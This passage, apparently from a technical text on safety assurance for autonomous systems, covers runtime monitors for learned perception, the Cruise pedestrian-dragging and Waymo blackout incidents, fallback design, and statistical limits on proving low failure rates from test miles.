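Păsăreanu and colleagues built a different kind of guard, which looks for patterns of neuron values inside TaxiNet that tend to accompany an error of more than 1 m or 5 degrees. If the guard finds one, the system takes another picture. The system aborts after a set number of failures in a row.

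| | All images | Images that pass the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 11,108 | 9,125 |
| Correct distance band (of five) | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Correct heading (of three) | 70.0% | 76.0% |

The guard lowered the computed probability of leaving the taxiway, but in the published counts it rejected only 1,143 of the 3,333 images with a wrong heading estimate, about a third, along with 840 whose estimate was correct. The small probability of an abort depends on pictures failing the check independently of one another. If each has a 17.9 per cent chance of failing, ten failures in a row would then happen about once in 30 million attempts. Failures would not be independent if the lens were dirty, because the dirt would spoil all ten pictures.

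### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

Even a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector can miss a network's errors. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) simulated a detector that always correctly identifies whether an image comes from outside the training distribution. They tested it on image classifiers, using two networks and 27 collections of unfamiliar images. Even when the unfamiliar images showed new classes, the detector missed more than 7 per cent of the classifier's errors in most cases, because the classifier also got ordinary images wrong. It missed more when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of known ones.

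A perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector also discards correct answers. Moderately brightening the CIFAR-10 images reduced one network's accuracy from 93.7 to 80.4 per cent. If brightened images count as OOD, the detector discards about four right answers for every wrong one. It is unclear whether they should count, and Guérin and colleagues consider this vagueness a defect of the OOD concept. They propose judging monitors by how well they detect inputs outside the model's scope, meaning those that the particular network gets wrong. Comparing six existing monitors by this standard gave different results from comparing them on OOD detection.

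A safety argument requires the guard to detect wrong estimates. A wrong estimate can take the aircraft off the taxiway even when the picture is ordinary, and an unusual picture does no harm if the estimate is right. The guard need not catch every wrong estimate, because the weakest assumption shows that some are harmless. Checking whether images resemble the training data can still support error detection. A guard that catches a third of the heading errors in a test set may catch a different fraction at dusk, and this check gives some warning that the test result no longer applies. Guérin and colleagues recommend including OOD images when testing error detectors, which helps with conditions that somebody thought to include.

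Recent work on automatic landing has adopted the distinction. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) treats scope as the region where a model is acceptably accurate, and separates monitoring for scope from monitoring for out-of-distribution inputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) starts from guidance by EASA, the European aviation safety agency, which asks for a system's inputs, outputs and internal representation of the situation to be monitored. The paper counts an image as out of scope if the network's internal features lack the meaningful content on which its estimates have been shown to depend. A computer can check this in flight without knowing the right answer. But the estimate may still be wrong when that content is present, so the test does not replace a measured error rate.

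### Sets of positions, and tests with moving aircraft

Another way to handle an unreliable estimate is to have the network output several possible positions. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) applies this idea to simulated taxiing with 15 combinations of distance and heading. Conformal prediction uses labelled images to decide how many combinations the output must include to contain the true one with, say, 95 per cent probability. A shield can then restrict the aircraft to commands that are safe for every combination in the output.

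The 95 per cent applies to each image separately. If misses are independent, the chance that the sets for 100 images all contain the truth is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. A miss need not be dangerous, since the next image may correct it, but 95 per cent is not the probability of a safe journey. The 95 per cent no longer holds if live images differ from the calibration images. Li and colleagues use conformal monitoring to illustrate this assumption of no distribution shift in their survey of assumptions behind published guarantees.

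*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) uses the same 15 combinations and verifies each scenario separately. This is better than using one average for all conditions, because error rates of 2 per cent by day and 20 per cent at dusk might average out to 5 per cent, which looks harmless. The method still requires a list of scenarios, and if snow is not on the list, there is no error rate to use when the aircraft meets snow.

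All these probabilities were calculated on models, whereas tests in a flight simulator include the continuous motion that the bands leave out. For *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), researchers at Berkeley ran TaxiNet in the X-Plane simulator for 30 seconds at a time from varied starting positions. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centre line, much stricter than the 8 m in the proofs. On the 11,108 images, the average error in TaxiNet's distance estimate was 1.185 m, which would use up most of the 1.5 m if the errors persisted from one image to the next.

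Runtime assurance has also been tested on real aircraft. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites Cofer and colleagues' 2020 work on learning-based taxiing and their 2022 flight test of a collision-avoidance network. The flight test is evidence that such a monitor can run on board, but avoiding other aircraft is a different task from finding a painted line in a camera image.

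### Choosing assumptions that a machine can check

Sanjit Seshia and colleagues proposed introspective environment modelling in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Designers using this approach identify assumptions about the environment that are sufficient for safety and that the system can monitor efficiently while it runs. Ideally, these assumptions are as weak as possible and a human operator can understand them, so that the system can explain why it may no longer be safe.

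These aims can conflict. For TaxiNet, the natural assumption relates each estimate to the true position, but the aircraft cannot check it without another sensor. The assumption about estimates alone is easy to check, but it relies more heavily on the model of the aircraft's motion, as the frozen camera shows. Often a machine can only judge how likely an assumption is to hold.

### Combining doubts about several assumptions

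Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, consider an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline by sonar and avoids obstacles. Its safety proof relies on six assumptions:

- A1: the vehicle is in a state from which verification succeeded.
- A2: it moves as the model predicts.
- A3: the error in the measured distance to an obstacle is within a limit.
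- A4: so are the errors in the distance and heading to the pipeline.
- A5: the detector misses no obstacle.
- A6: it reports no obstacle that isn't there.

They are not all relevant at once. When the detector reports an obstacle, A5 does not matter, and when it reports none, A3 and A6 do not. The proof therefore applies if

(no obstacle reported ∧ A1 ∧ A2 ∧ A4 ∧ A5) ∨ (obstacle reported ∧ A1 ∧ A2 ∧ A3 ∧ A4 ∧ A6)

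The paper prints this formula with A5 and A6 swapped, which contradicts its explanation of the formula. A monitor built from the printed version would ignore missed obstacles in the only case where they matter.

In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) then tested a simpler version with two monitors. One tracks many possible positions and headings of the vehicle and calculates the share from which the vehicle is verified to be safe. The other measures how well the last four observations fit the model of motion and sensing. The researchers first adjusted both monitors on runs with known outcomes, so that an assumption given a confidence of 0.8 would hold about 80 per cent of the time.

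Suppose the monitors report 0.9 and 0.8. If the two assumptions are independent, both hold with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Without independence, the probability could be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.8. Multiplication can still be overconfident, because different pairs of reports give the same product. Even assuming perfectly adjusted monitors and some independence conditions, the researchers could guarantee only that both assumptions hold with probability at least x² when the product is x, so they also tried squaring the product.

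They simulated 194 runs in which the vehicle had to make a sharp left turn near the pipeline, with a 33 per cent chance that a fin would stick. A moment counted as safe if the vehicle stayed between 10 and 50 m from the pipeline for the next 30 seconds. The table shows how well each confidence value predicted safety, averaged over 20 random splits of the data. Calibration error is the average gap between the confidence and the actual frequency of safe outcomes. Overconfidence is the largest amount by which confidence exceeded that frequency in any of ten ranges.

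| Confidence value | Calibration error | Overconfidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| State monitor alone | 0.111 | 0.316 | 0.796 |
| Model monitor alone | 0.239 | 0.317 | 0.659 |
| Product | 0.107 | 0.184 | 0.821 |
| Product squared | 0.239 | −0.044 | 0.821 |
| Weighted average | 0.188 | 0.417 | 0.807 |
| Logistic regression | 0.079 | 0.143 | 0.829 |
| Sequential Bayes | 0.140 | 0.220 | 0.917 |

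The weighted average was the most overconfident. If one assumption has certainly failed and the other certainly holds, an equally weighted average is still 0.5, although the proof no longer applies. The squared product was the only cautious choice, but its calibration error was more than twice that of the plain product. Logistic regression and the Bayesian method did well partly because they learned from data in which both monitors ran together. The other methods do not need such data, so separate teams can develop the monitors.

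Even the plain product was overconfident by 0.184 in its worst range, so a reading of 0.9 could mean a true chance of safety nearer 0.7. That may be good enough for deciding when to slow down or call an operator, but it is far from the one-in-a-billion figures that are the goal of safety proofs.

Ruchkin and colleagues point out that their method needs no complete list of hazards. Like the braking robot's model monitor, it can detect problems the model leaves out, such as a stuck fin. But the combined confidence covers only the assumptions in the formula. In this experiment there were two, and neither concerned obstacles, so the confidence could stay high while the vehicle headed for a wreck lying across the pipeline.

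## Two San Francisco incidents in which the fallback failed

A monitor can signal a machine to slow down or call an operator, but that only helps if slowing down is safe and the operator answers. The usual fallback for road vehicles is to reach a minimal risk condition, which the engineering standard SAE J3016 defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) warns that the name suggests more safety than the definition requires, because the remaining risk need not be the lowest possible and the standard explicitly excludes safety from its scope.

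Engineers call a system fail-safe if it can enter a safe state after a failure, usually by stopping. A fail-operational system has to keep working after a failure because it has no safe state within reach. An aircraft on a taxiway can stop, but in flight it needs enough working equipment to reach a runway. Robots don't always fit clearly into one type. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that an immediate stop can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing or carrying a load. A car can stop almost anywhere, but to stop at the side of the road, it has to be fail-operational for the few seconds it takes to get there.

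### A pedestrian under a Cruise car

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was waiting at a red light in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light changed, both cars drove towards the crosswalk on the far side of the junction. A woman entered the crosswalk against the signal, passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled.

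Cruise (2024) released a legal review of the incident by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and an engineering review by the consultancy Exponent. The table lists the events in order, with times measured from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise software orders braking and steering |
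| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her underneath |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest |

Between the two stops, the car dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph (3.4 m/s).

Before the crash, the software had checked whether the Nissan or the pedestrian might get in the Cruise car's way, but not whether they might collide with each other. Koopman quotes Cruise staff who called it an "insane hypothetical" to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such an impact. The software still did better than Uber's in Tempe in one respect, because it braked for something occupying the space ahead even though it had lost track of the woman as a pedestrian.

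Exponent concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting the pedestrian. But it also calculated that a brake command 0.78 seconds before contact would have prevented the collision, and the Nissan had hit her more than two seconds before that. Koopman therefore considers the collision avoidable. A human driver would probably have hit her too, according to Exponent, but would not have driven on afterwards without checking.

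### How the software chose to pull over

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the car's response to a collision depended on what it had hit, which side of the car was involved, and how severe the impact seemed. The car correctly detected that it had hit something. The software then used the object's last tracked position to determine where the impact had occurred. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors used for this tracking could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

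The rule for this side impact was to pull over into the outermost lane, whereas after a frontal impact with a pedestrian the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not treat the spot as a place to stop. The car set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping.

Exponent found no hardware or software fault that contributed to the incident. The car carried out its fallback as designed, but in response to a situation that did not exist.

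The woman's legs were visible in a side camera the whole time. The software detected them briefly but neither classified nor tracked them. The car stopped only because a check found that its left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which put the car in what Cruise called a degraded state. Koopman writes that it might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet. Like the braking robot's model monitor, the wheel check worked without identifying the cause. But the car had been moving for four seconds before the check triggered, and it took another three to stop.

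Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. It estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 to 100 million miles. It wrote that the car would have remained stationary with the updated software.

### A fleet waiting for answers

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had 829 cars driving in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

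Sometimes, however, a car asks a remote employee to confirm that it may proceed. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) explained that a car waits until somebody answers. From about 5 p.m., cars sent far more requests than usual, and answers took longer. Some cars waited at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

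The fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, almost two per car. In more than 96 per cent of them, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. The count includes stops with other causes, such as traffic jams, so dividing it by 7,000 would not give a failure rate per dark signal.

SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving self-driving cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. A public transport vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent most of the two and a half hours on hold. Responders moved at least four cars themselves, but Waymo knew of only two.

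The agency warns that its staff had more urgent work than recording such incidents, and that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut. Based on its records, the trouble appears to have started earlier than Waymo implied. Waymo reported no notable problems at dark signals in the first hours, but firefighters who reached the failed substation at 2:20 p.m. had to move a Waymo car that was blocking traffic.

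Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks and that cars could lose contact with their remote staff. Waymo attributes the failure to the backlog of requests. Koopman took a similar view in Fortune (2025). He described an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, and said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars had trouble.

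By the end of January 2026, Waymo had made two changes. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now alerts its staff, so they can step in sooner. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests.

### Why a test with one car would miss this

A procedure can work well for each car and still fail for the fleet. As an invented example, suppose 800 cars share 20 remote employees. Each request takes half a minute to answer, so the team can handle 40 a minute. On a normal day, each car sends about one request an hour. That makes about 13 requests a minute, and hardly any car has to wait.

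During a power cut, each car sends the team a request after every 10 minutes of driving. If the team could answer promptly, the fleet would make nearly 80 requests a minute, about twice as many as the team can handle. The queue grows until 400 cars are driving and 400 are stopped, waiting for answers. The moving cars then make only 40 requests a minute, which the team can handle, but each request takes 10 minutes instead of half a minute. This happens even though every car follows its instructions and every employee works at full speed.

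A test with one car would show only the half-minute wait. The power cut is a common cause, a single event that triggers the same fallback in many machines at once, so staffing for the average number of requests does not protect against it. But if each car sent a request after 30 minutes of driving instead of 10, the fleet would make at most 27 requests a minute and the long queue would disappear.

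A commentary from Stanford CIS describes pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. One car may then have to move before another can, and remote assistance that treats each car separately may handle this badly.

### Four requirements for a fallback

Cruise's car moved when it should have stayed where it was, and many of Waymo's cars stood still when they should have moved, so neither "always stop" nor "always clear the road" would have been the right rule in both incidents. The incidents support four more general requirements, some better than others.

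A fallback should rest on few assumptions. As with the robot on the wet floor, it should not depend on the assumption whose failure triggers it. Cruise's software lost track of the pedestrian, then used the same tracking data to choose its response. Pulling over required both correct tracking and a correct map, whereas staying put required neither. The wheel check worked because it used different information. In Waymo's case, a car unsure about a dark traffic signal needed help from a remote employee, but the power cut that darkened the signal also kept the employees busy. Marking areas without power makes the cars less dependent on those employees, but someone has to notice the power cut and mark the right area.

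A fallback that waits for help also needs a deadline, after which the machine does something else. Waymo describes no such limit for its confirmation requests. A car could, for example, leave the junction and park after one minute without an answer, if it can do so safely. The Cruise collision does not support a deadline in the same way, because that car hardly waited. In Koopman's timeline, remote staff connected within five seconds, when the car was already pulling over. He argues that a brief wait for them after a collision is justified even if the car blocks traffic. If nobody answers, a car that may have a person underneath it should still not move. A deadline is therefore useful only if the designers have chosen a safe action to follow it, which depends on why the car is waiting.

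Only the Waymo incident supports the third requirement, to test the fallback under common-cause load. The Cruise crash involved a single car, and nothing suggests that a larger test fleet would have exposed the error. All 950 vehicles shared the flaw, but each would have needed its own rare collision to trigger it. A test for Waymo's problem would have had to turn off hundreds of traffic signals at once, at least in simulation, and include the people who answer requests and the first-responder hotline. San Francisco's agencies want regulators to require companies to have emergency plans that match the size of their fleets, and to test those plans with the city in tabletop exercises and, on request, on the road. During an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers had already called the hotline five times, for 38 minutes in all, without an effective response.

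Finally, the choice of fallback should allow for the harm of stopping. Let q be the probability that moving would injure somebody, H the harm if it does, c the harm per minute of blocking the road, and t the number of minutes until someone can check. Waiting is better than moving if

qH > ct

After the Cruise collision, q was high because the car had just hit something its software treated as a pedestrian, and remote staff could have looked within seconds. At a dark junction, q was small for a car that could take its turn safely, while t grew with the queue and c grew with each additional stopped car. An ambulance behind the car raises c further. The car's sensors may not detect the ambulance and cannot measure the queue, so the company has to supply some of this information.

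Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier Cruise cars for blocking traffic may have influenced Cruise's decision to make its cars pull over so readily. If so, the designers considered the harm of stopping but gave too little weight to the possibility that the software had misunderstood the collision.

### When the desired behaviour is out of reach

Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) write in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* that engineers have tools for specifying what a system should do, and sometimes for generating a design that does it. There is less work on specifying what would be reasonable for the system to do when it can no longer behave as desired. A monitor can detect that a vehicle's brakes have weakened, but it cannot determine whether the vehicle should brake earlier in future, drive only in less hazardous conditions or stop altogether. Leahy and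 colleagues call identifying and verifying the right fallback "non-trivial".

They also want methods that can distinguish a system outside its operating envelope from one whose model describes that envelope badly. The power cut shows why this can be difficult. Waymo had designed its cars for dark signals, so they were meant to handle each junction. But a description of roads, weather and traffic lights would not have included how many other cars were waiting for the same employees.

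One approach is graded degradation, in which the system gives up only as much capability as it has to. Cruise's system had five degraded states.

| State | What is wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a harmless malfunction | finishes its shift |
| 2 | a tolerable malfunction in a safety system | completes its trip, with stricter limits if necessary, then returns for repair |
| 3 | a malfunction that puts its ability to drive at risk | pulls over at the side of the road |
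| 4 | partial loss of the main driving system | slows gradually and steers out of high-risk areas, using a secondary system |
| 5 | total loss of the main driving system | stops quickly in its lane |

This preserves service after small faults and avoids unnecessary stops in traffic. But the states rank how well the car can still drive, not how accurately it models its surroundings. Before the crash, the car was in none of these states. Losing track of a pedestrian who had just been hit by another car did not count as a malfunction, so it did not restrict what the car could do next.

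Handover to a human can cover situations missing from such a table, since a person looking at the video might have recognised at once that someone was under the car. But handover works only if the person has enough information, time and authority to act. Uber's operator was in the car but not watching the road. Cruise's remote staff were watching within seconds, but the car did not wait for them. Waymo's cars did wait, but there were too many for the remote staff to handle promptly. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, calls for federal rules requiring backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. More staff would shorten the queue, but would help little if they relied on the same mobile network. Koopman argues that a safety supervisor inside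 the Cruise car could have prevented the dragging. A supervisor in every car would also avoid a shared queue, but the service would no longer be driverless.

Abstention, or declining to act, requires the least understanding of the situation. An image classifier can usually answer "unknown" without doing much harm, and a car should usually stay still after a collision. But a car that abstains in the middle of a junction becomes an obstacle, and an aircraft in flight cannot abstain. Abstaining does less harm before the machine is in a situation where it has to act. Waymo could have stopped accepting trips in the blacked-out area while its staff were still keeping up with requests. When it did suspend service, the cars already on the road still had to get through the dark junctions. Reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 p.m.

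## Driverless test miles: the probability of failures never yet seen

Waymo's cars had coped with smaller power cuts before December 2025, but that record was a poor guide to how they would handle a larger one. The same problem arises with any failure that has not happened yet. From the number of miles its cars have driven without the failure, a company can calculate an upper limit on how common it could be. That limit falls slowly as the miles add up, and it applies only to the conditions in which the cars drove.

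### The rule of three

Suppose each mile is an independent trial with the same unknown probability p of a failure. The probability of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5 per cent and take natural logarithms:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

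p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. If p were above 3/n, a failure-free record this long would occur less than 5 per cent of the time, so statisticians call 3/n a 95 per cent upper confidence bound. The probability that p is below 3/n also depends on what one believed before the test, so it need not be 95 per cent.

Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that if a self-driving car covers a million miles safely without its test driver intervening, its failure rate is "probably" less than one in a million miles. If the rate were exactly one in a million, the car would have a 37 per cent (e⁻¹) chance of completing the distance without a failure. The record therefore supports their claim with 63 per cent confidence, which makes "probably" a fair description. Reaching 95 per cent confidence requires three million failure-free miles, or about 4.7 million miles if one failure occurs.

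### From 275 million miles to Waymo's record

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, applied this calculation to road deaths. The United States then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles of driving. With the more exact value of 2.996 in place of 3, a fleet would need

2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years. Estimating the rate to within 20 per cent would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone before they released the cars.

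Waymo has since driven almost as far as the first of these distances, largely by carrying passengers. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares its crashes per million miles with an estimate for human drivers in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
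| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The published percentages imply three crashes with a serious injury or a death, where human drivers would have had about 58. The result for serious crashes is strong despite the small count, because even the upper end of its 95 per cent confidence interval, 8.8 crashes, is 85 per cent below 58.

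Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. Its count of serious crashes includes fatal ones, so at most three were fatal, unless police reports that Waymo could not obtain would add to the count. The 95 per cent upper bound is 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles if none was fatal, 1.7 if one was and 2.9 if all three were. Even with no fatal crashes, the mileage is barely enough to rule out a rate above the average that Kalra and Paddock used.

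That average is also a poor comparison for Waymo. It includes freeways, which Waymo's comparison leaves out, and it counts deaths, whereas a fleet counts how many of its vehicles were in fatal crashes. Waymo illustrates the effect of the choice of unit with two cars that each drive 100 miles and then collide. There has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. Comparing a fleet's rate per vehicle with a national rate per crash therefore makes the fleet look worse than it is.

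Waymo's other evidence about deaths comes from simulation. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about how human drivers kill people, but it cannot reveal a fatal mistake that few human drivers would make, such as pulling over with a pedestrian under the car.

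The 271.3 million miles also combine many software releases, whereas the rule of three assumes one unchanging system. Waymo replies that researchers commonly pool versions in studies of safety technology, and that it assesses each release separately before using it. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the service's effect so far, but a flaw introduced in the latest release could have appeared only in the miles driven with that release.

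### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

Designers of critical aircraft systems aim for at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. With 1,000 copies running at once, it would still take 340 years. Targets for road vehicles can be nearly as strict. *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) gives one death in 100 million hours as an example of acceptable risk for a truck on a freeway. Demonstrating that rate would take 300 million hours without a death, or 18 billion miles at 60 mph.

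Butler and Finelli examined ways around this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), and the most tempting is redundancy. As Dalrymple and colleagues point out, if two components fail independently, each with probability at most 1/n, both fail with probability at most 1/n². Two components that each fail less than once in about 32,000 hours would then fail in the same hour less than once in a billion hours, and testing each takes only 95,000 hours.

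The calculation is valid only if the programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli cite experiments in which programs written by separate teams failed on the same inputs more often than they would if their failures were independent. To show that joint failures are as rare as one in a billion hours, a tester has to observe the pair for billions of hours, which redundancy was supposed to make unnecessary.

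Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose somebody begins with no idea of the failure rate λ and treats every value as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, Bayes' rule gives λ the probability density te^(−λt). The chance that the system survives another s hours is then

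∫ te^(−λt) e^(−λs) dλ = t/(t + s)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is one half, and the chance of a billion more is one in a million. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours requires observing a billion first. So anyone who is confident of such reliability after a short test must have been confident before it.

### Adding a proof to the test record

A safety proof could justify some of that earlier confidence. However, Bayes' rule needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and few engineers could defend a complete set. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) addresses this problem with conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a partial belief and assumes the worst about everything else.

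Let θ be the probability, before any driving, that a car can never have the failure in its real surroundings. The assessor wants to claim that the failure rate is at most p per mile. The worst case puts the remaining probability, 1 − θ, just above p, where the claim is false but a clean record is as likely as possible. After n clean miles, the probability that the claim is true is then at least

θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ)

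The table gives the clean miles needed for a 95 per cent probability that the rate is at most one per million.

| Prior belief θ | Clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.1 million |
| 50% | 2.9 million |
| 90% | 750,000 |
| 95% | none |

A proof that justifies a θ of 90 per cent cuts the test to a quarter of the length that the rule of three requires. With the same θ, a target of one failure in a billion hours still requires 750 million hours of testing, or 85,000 years, so confidence in meeting it has to come almost entirely from θ.

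The proof helps more with the chance of a failure in the very next mile. The failure rate that contributes most to this chance is about 1/n, which is high enough to matter but low enough that n miles could plausibly pass without a failure. The chance is therefore at most (1 − θ)/θ × 1/(en). With θ at 90 per cent and a million clean miles, this limit is about one in 24 million. Without the proof, and with all failure rates treated as equally likely before testing, the chance is about one in a million.

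All of this depends on θ, which has to account for both mistakes in the proof and anything the world model leaves out. An assessor who bases θ only on the quality of the proof will set θ too high.

### How much of the log is new?

Besides a count of failures, a company usually has a log of unusual events, sorted by type. The number of types that have appeared only once provides information about the types that have not yet appeared. Alan Turing discovered how to use this information during his wartime work on German codes, and his colleague I. J. Good published the method in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (1953).

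Suppose a fleet has logged 10,000 events, and 12 of them belong to types seen once. Take any event out of the log and compare it with the other 9,999. Its type is new to them only if it is one of the 12. If events are independent and their probabilities don't change, the next event is in the same position as the one taken out. The probability that it belongs to a new type is therefore about

12 / 10,000 = 0.12%

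The algebra confirms this. If type i has probability pᵢ, the chance that the first N events miss it and the next event belongs to it is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ. Adding up over all types gives

P(next event is of a new type) = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ

In a log of N + 1 events, the expected number of types seen exactly once is

(N + 1) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ

Dividing the second expression by N + 1 gives the first. In a long log, one event more or less hardly matters, so the number of types seen once, divided by the number of events, is a good estimate. With only 12 such types, the estimate could easily be a third too high or too low.

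The Good-Turing estimate can be calculated without knowing what the missing types are or how many there are. Like the ferry company's record of failed crossings, it gives a single probability for everything unlisted, but it also covers kinds of event that have never occurred.

Marcel Böhme applied the idea to software in *STADS: Software Testing as Species Discovery* (2018). A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program millions of random inputs to look for crashes. Böhme treats each input as an animal caught in a forest, and each part of the program that the input reaches as a species. If a fuzzer has found no bugs, a first bug would count as a new species. The probability that the next input reveals any new species is therefore an upper limit on the probability that it reveals a bug.

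Many fuzzers break the assumption of unchanging probabilities. When an input reaches new code, they save it and produce variations of it, so each discovery makes further discoveries more likely. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), Böhme and colleagues found that the ordinary estimate of the remaining risk is then substantially too low, and they developed estimators that allow for the changing probabilities. An engineer who trusted the ordinary estimate might stop testing when the real risk called for a campaign many times longer.

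A car company can treat driving scenarios as species in the same way and use the estimate to judge how completely its test drives cover them. The estimate depends on how the company sorts scenarios into types. If the log has one type for "object on road", a charred trailer and a tumbleweed are two sightings of the same type. If it records the size and colour of every object, almost every event is a new type. An event that fits no suitable type may end up under "other", where it is then counted as familiar.

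The estimate also does not measure severity. A new type of event could be a pigeon in an unusual place or a person trapped under the car. Two fleets can have the same 0.12 per cent chance that the next event is new, even if new events injure somebody one time in a million in one fleet and one time in ten in the other. Unless the company has another reason to think unfamiliar events are mild, it needs a fallback that works without identifying what has happened.

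### Fixing every failure that appears

Suppose a company repairs each kind of failure perfectly the first time it occurs. How fast the risk falls depends on how it is divided among the kinds of failure. The table gives the failure rate that remains after repairs for three invented fleets, which all begin with 10 failures per million miles.

| Kinds of failure | After 1 million miles | After 10 million | After 100 million |
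|---|---|---|---|
| 10, equally common | 3.7 | 0.0005 | practically 0 |
| no limit, the kth being k² times rarer than the first | 2.2 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| 100,000, equally rare | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.9 |

Each figure comes from the same sum. A kind of failure that occurs at a rate of λ per mile has probability e^(−λn) of still being unrepaired after n miles, so the expected remaining failure rate is the sum of λe^(−λn) over all kinds.

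In the first fleet, each kind of failure happens about once per million miles, and ten repairs eliminate them. In the last, each happens once in ten billion miles, and almost 1,000 repairs over 100 million miles lower the failure rate by 1 per cent. The middle fleet has a heavy tail: rare kinds of failure together account for much of the risk. Each tenfold reduction in its failure rate takes a hundred times as many miles. In *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018), Koopman warned that a long series of successful fixes may leave a vehicle little safer if most surprises occur only once.

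A company can tell which fleet it resembles by checking whether its failures repeat. If most failures are kinds it has seen before, the remaining risk is probably concentrated and repairs will help. If nearly every failure is a new kind, the Good-Turing estimate stays high and another thousand repairs may change little. Real repairs can also introduce new faults, which the table does not include.

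### Making rare failures common in simulation

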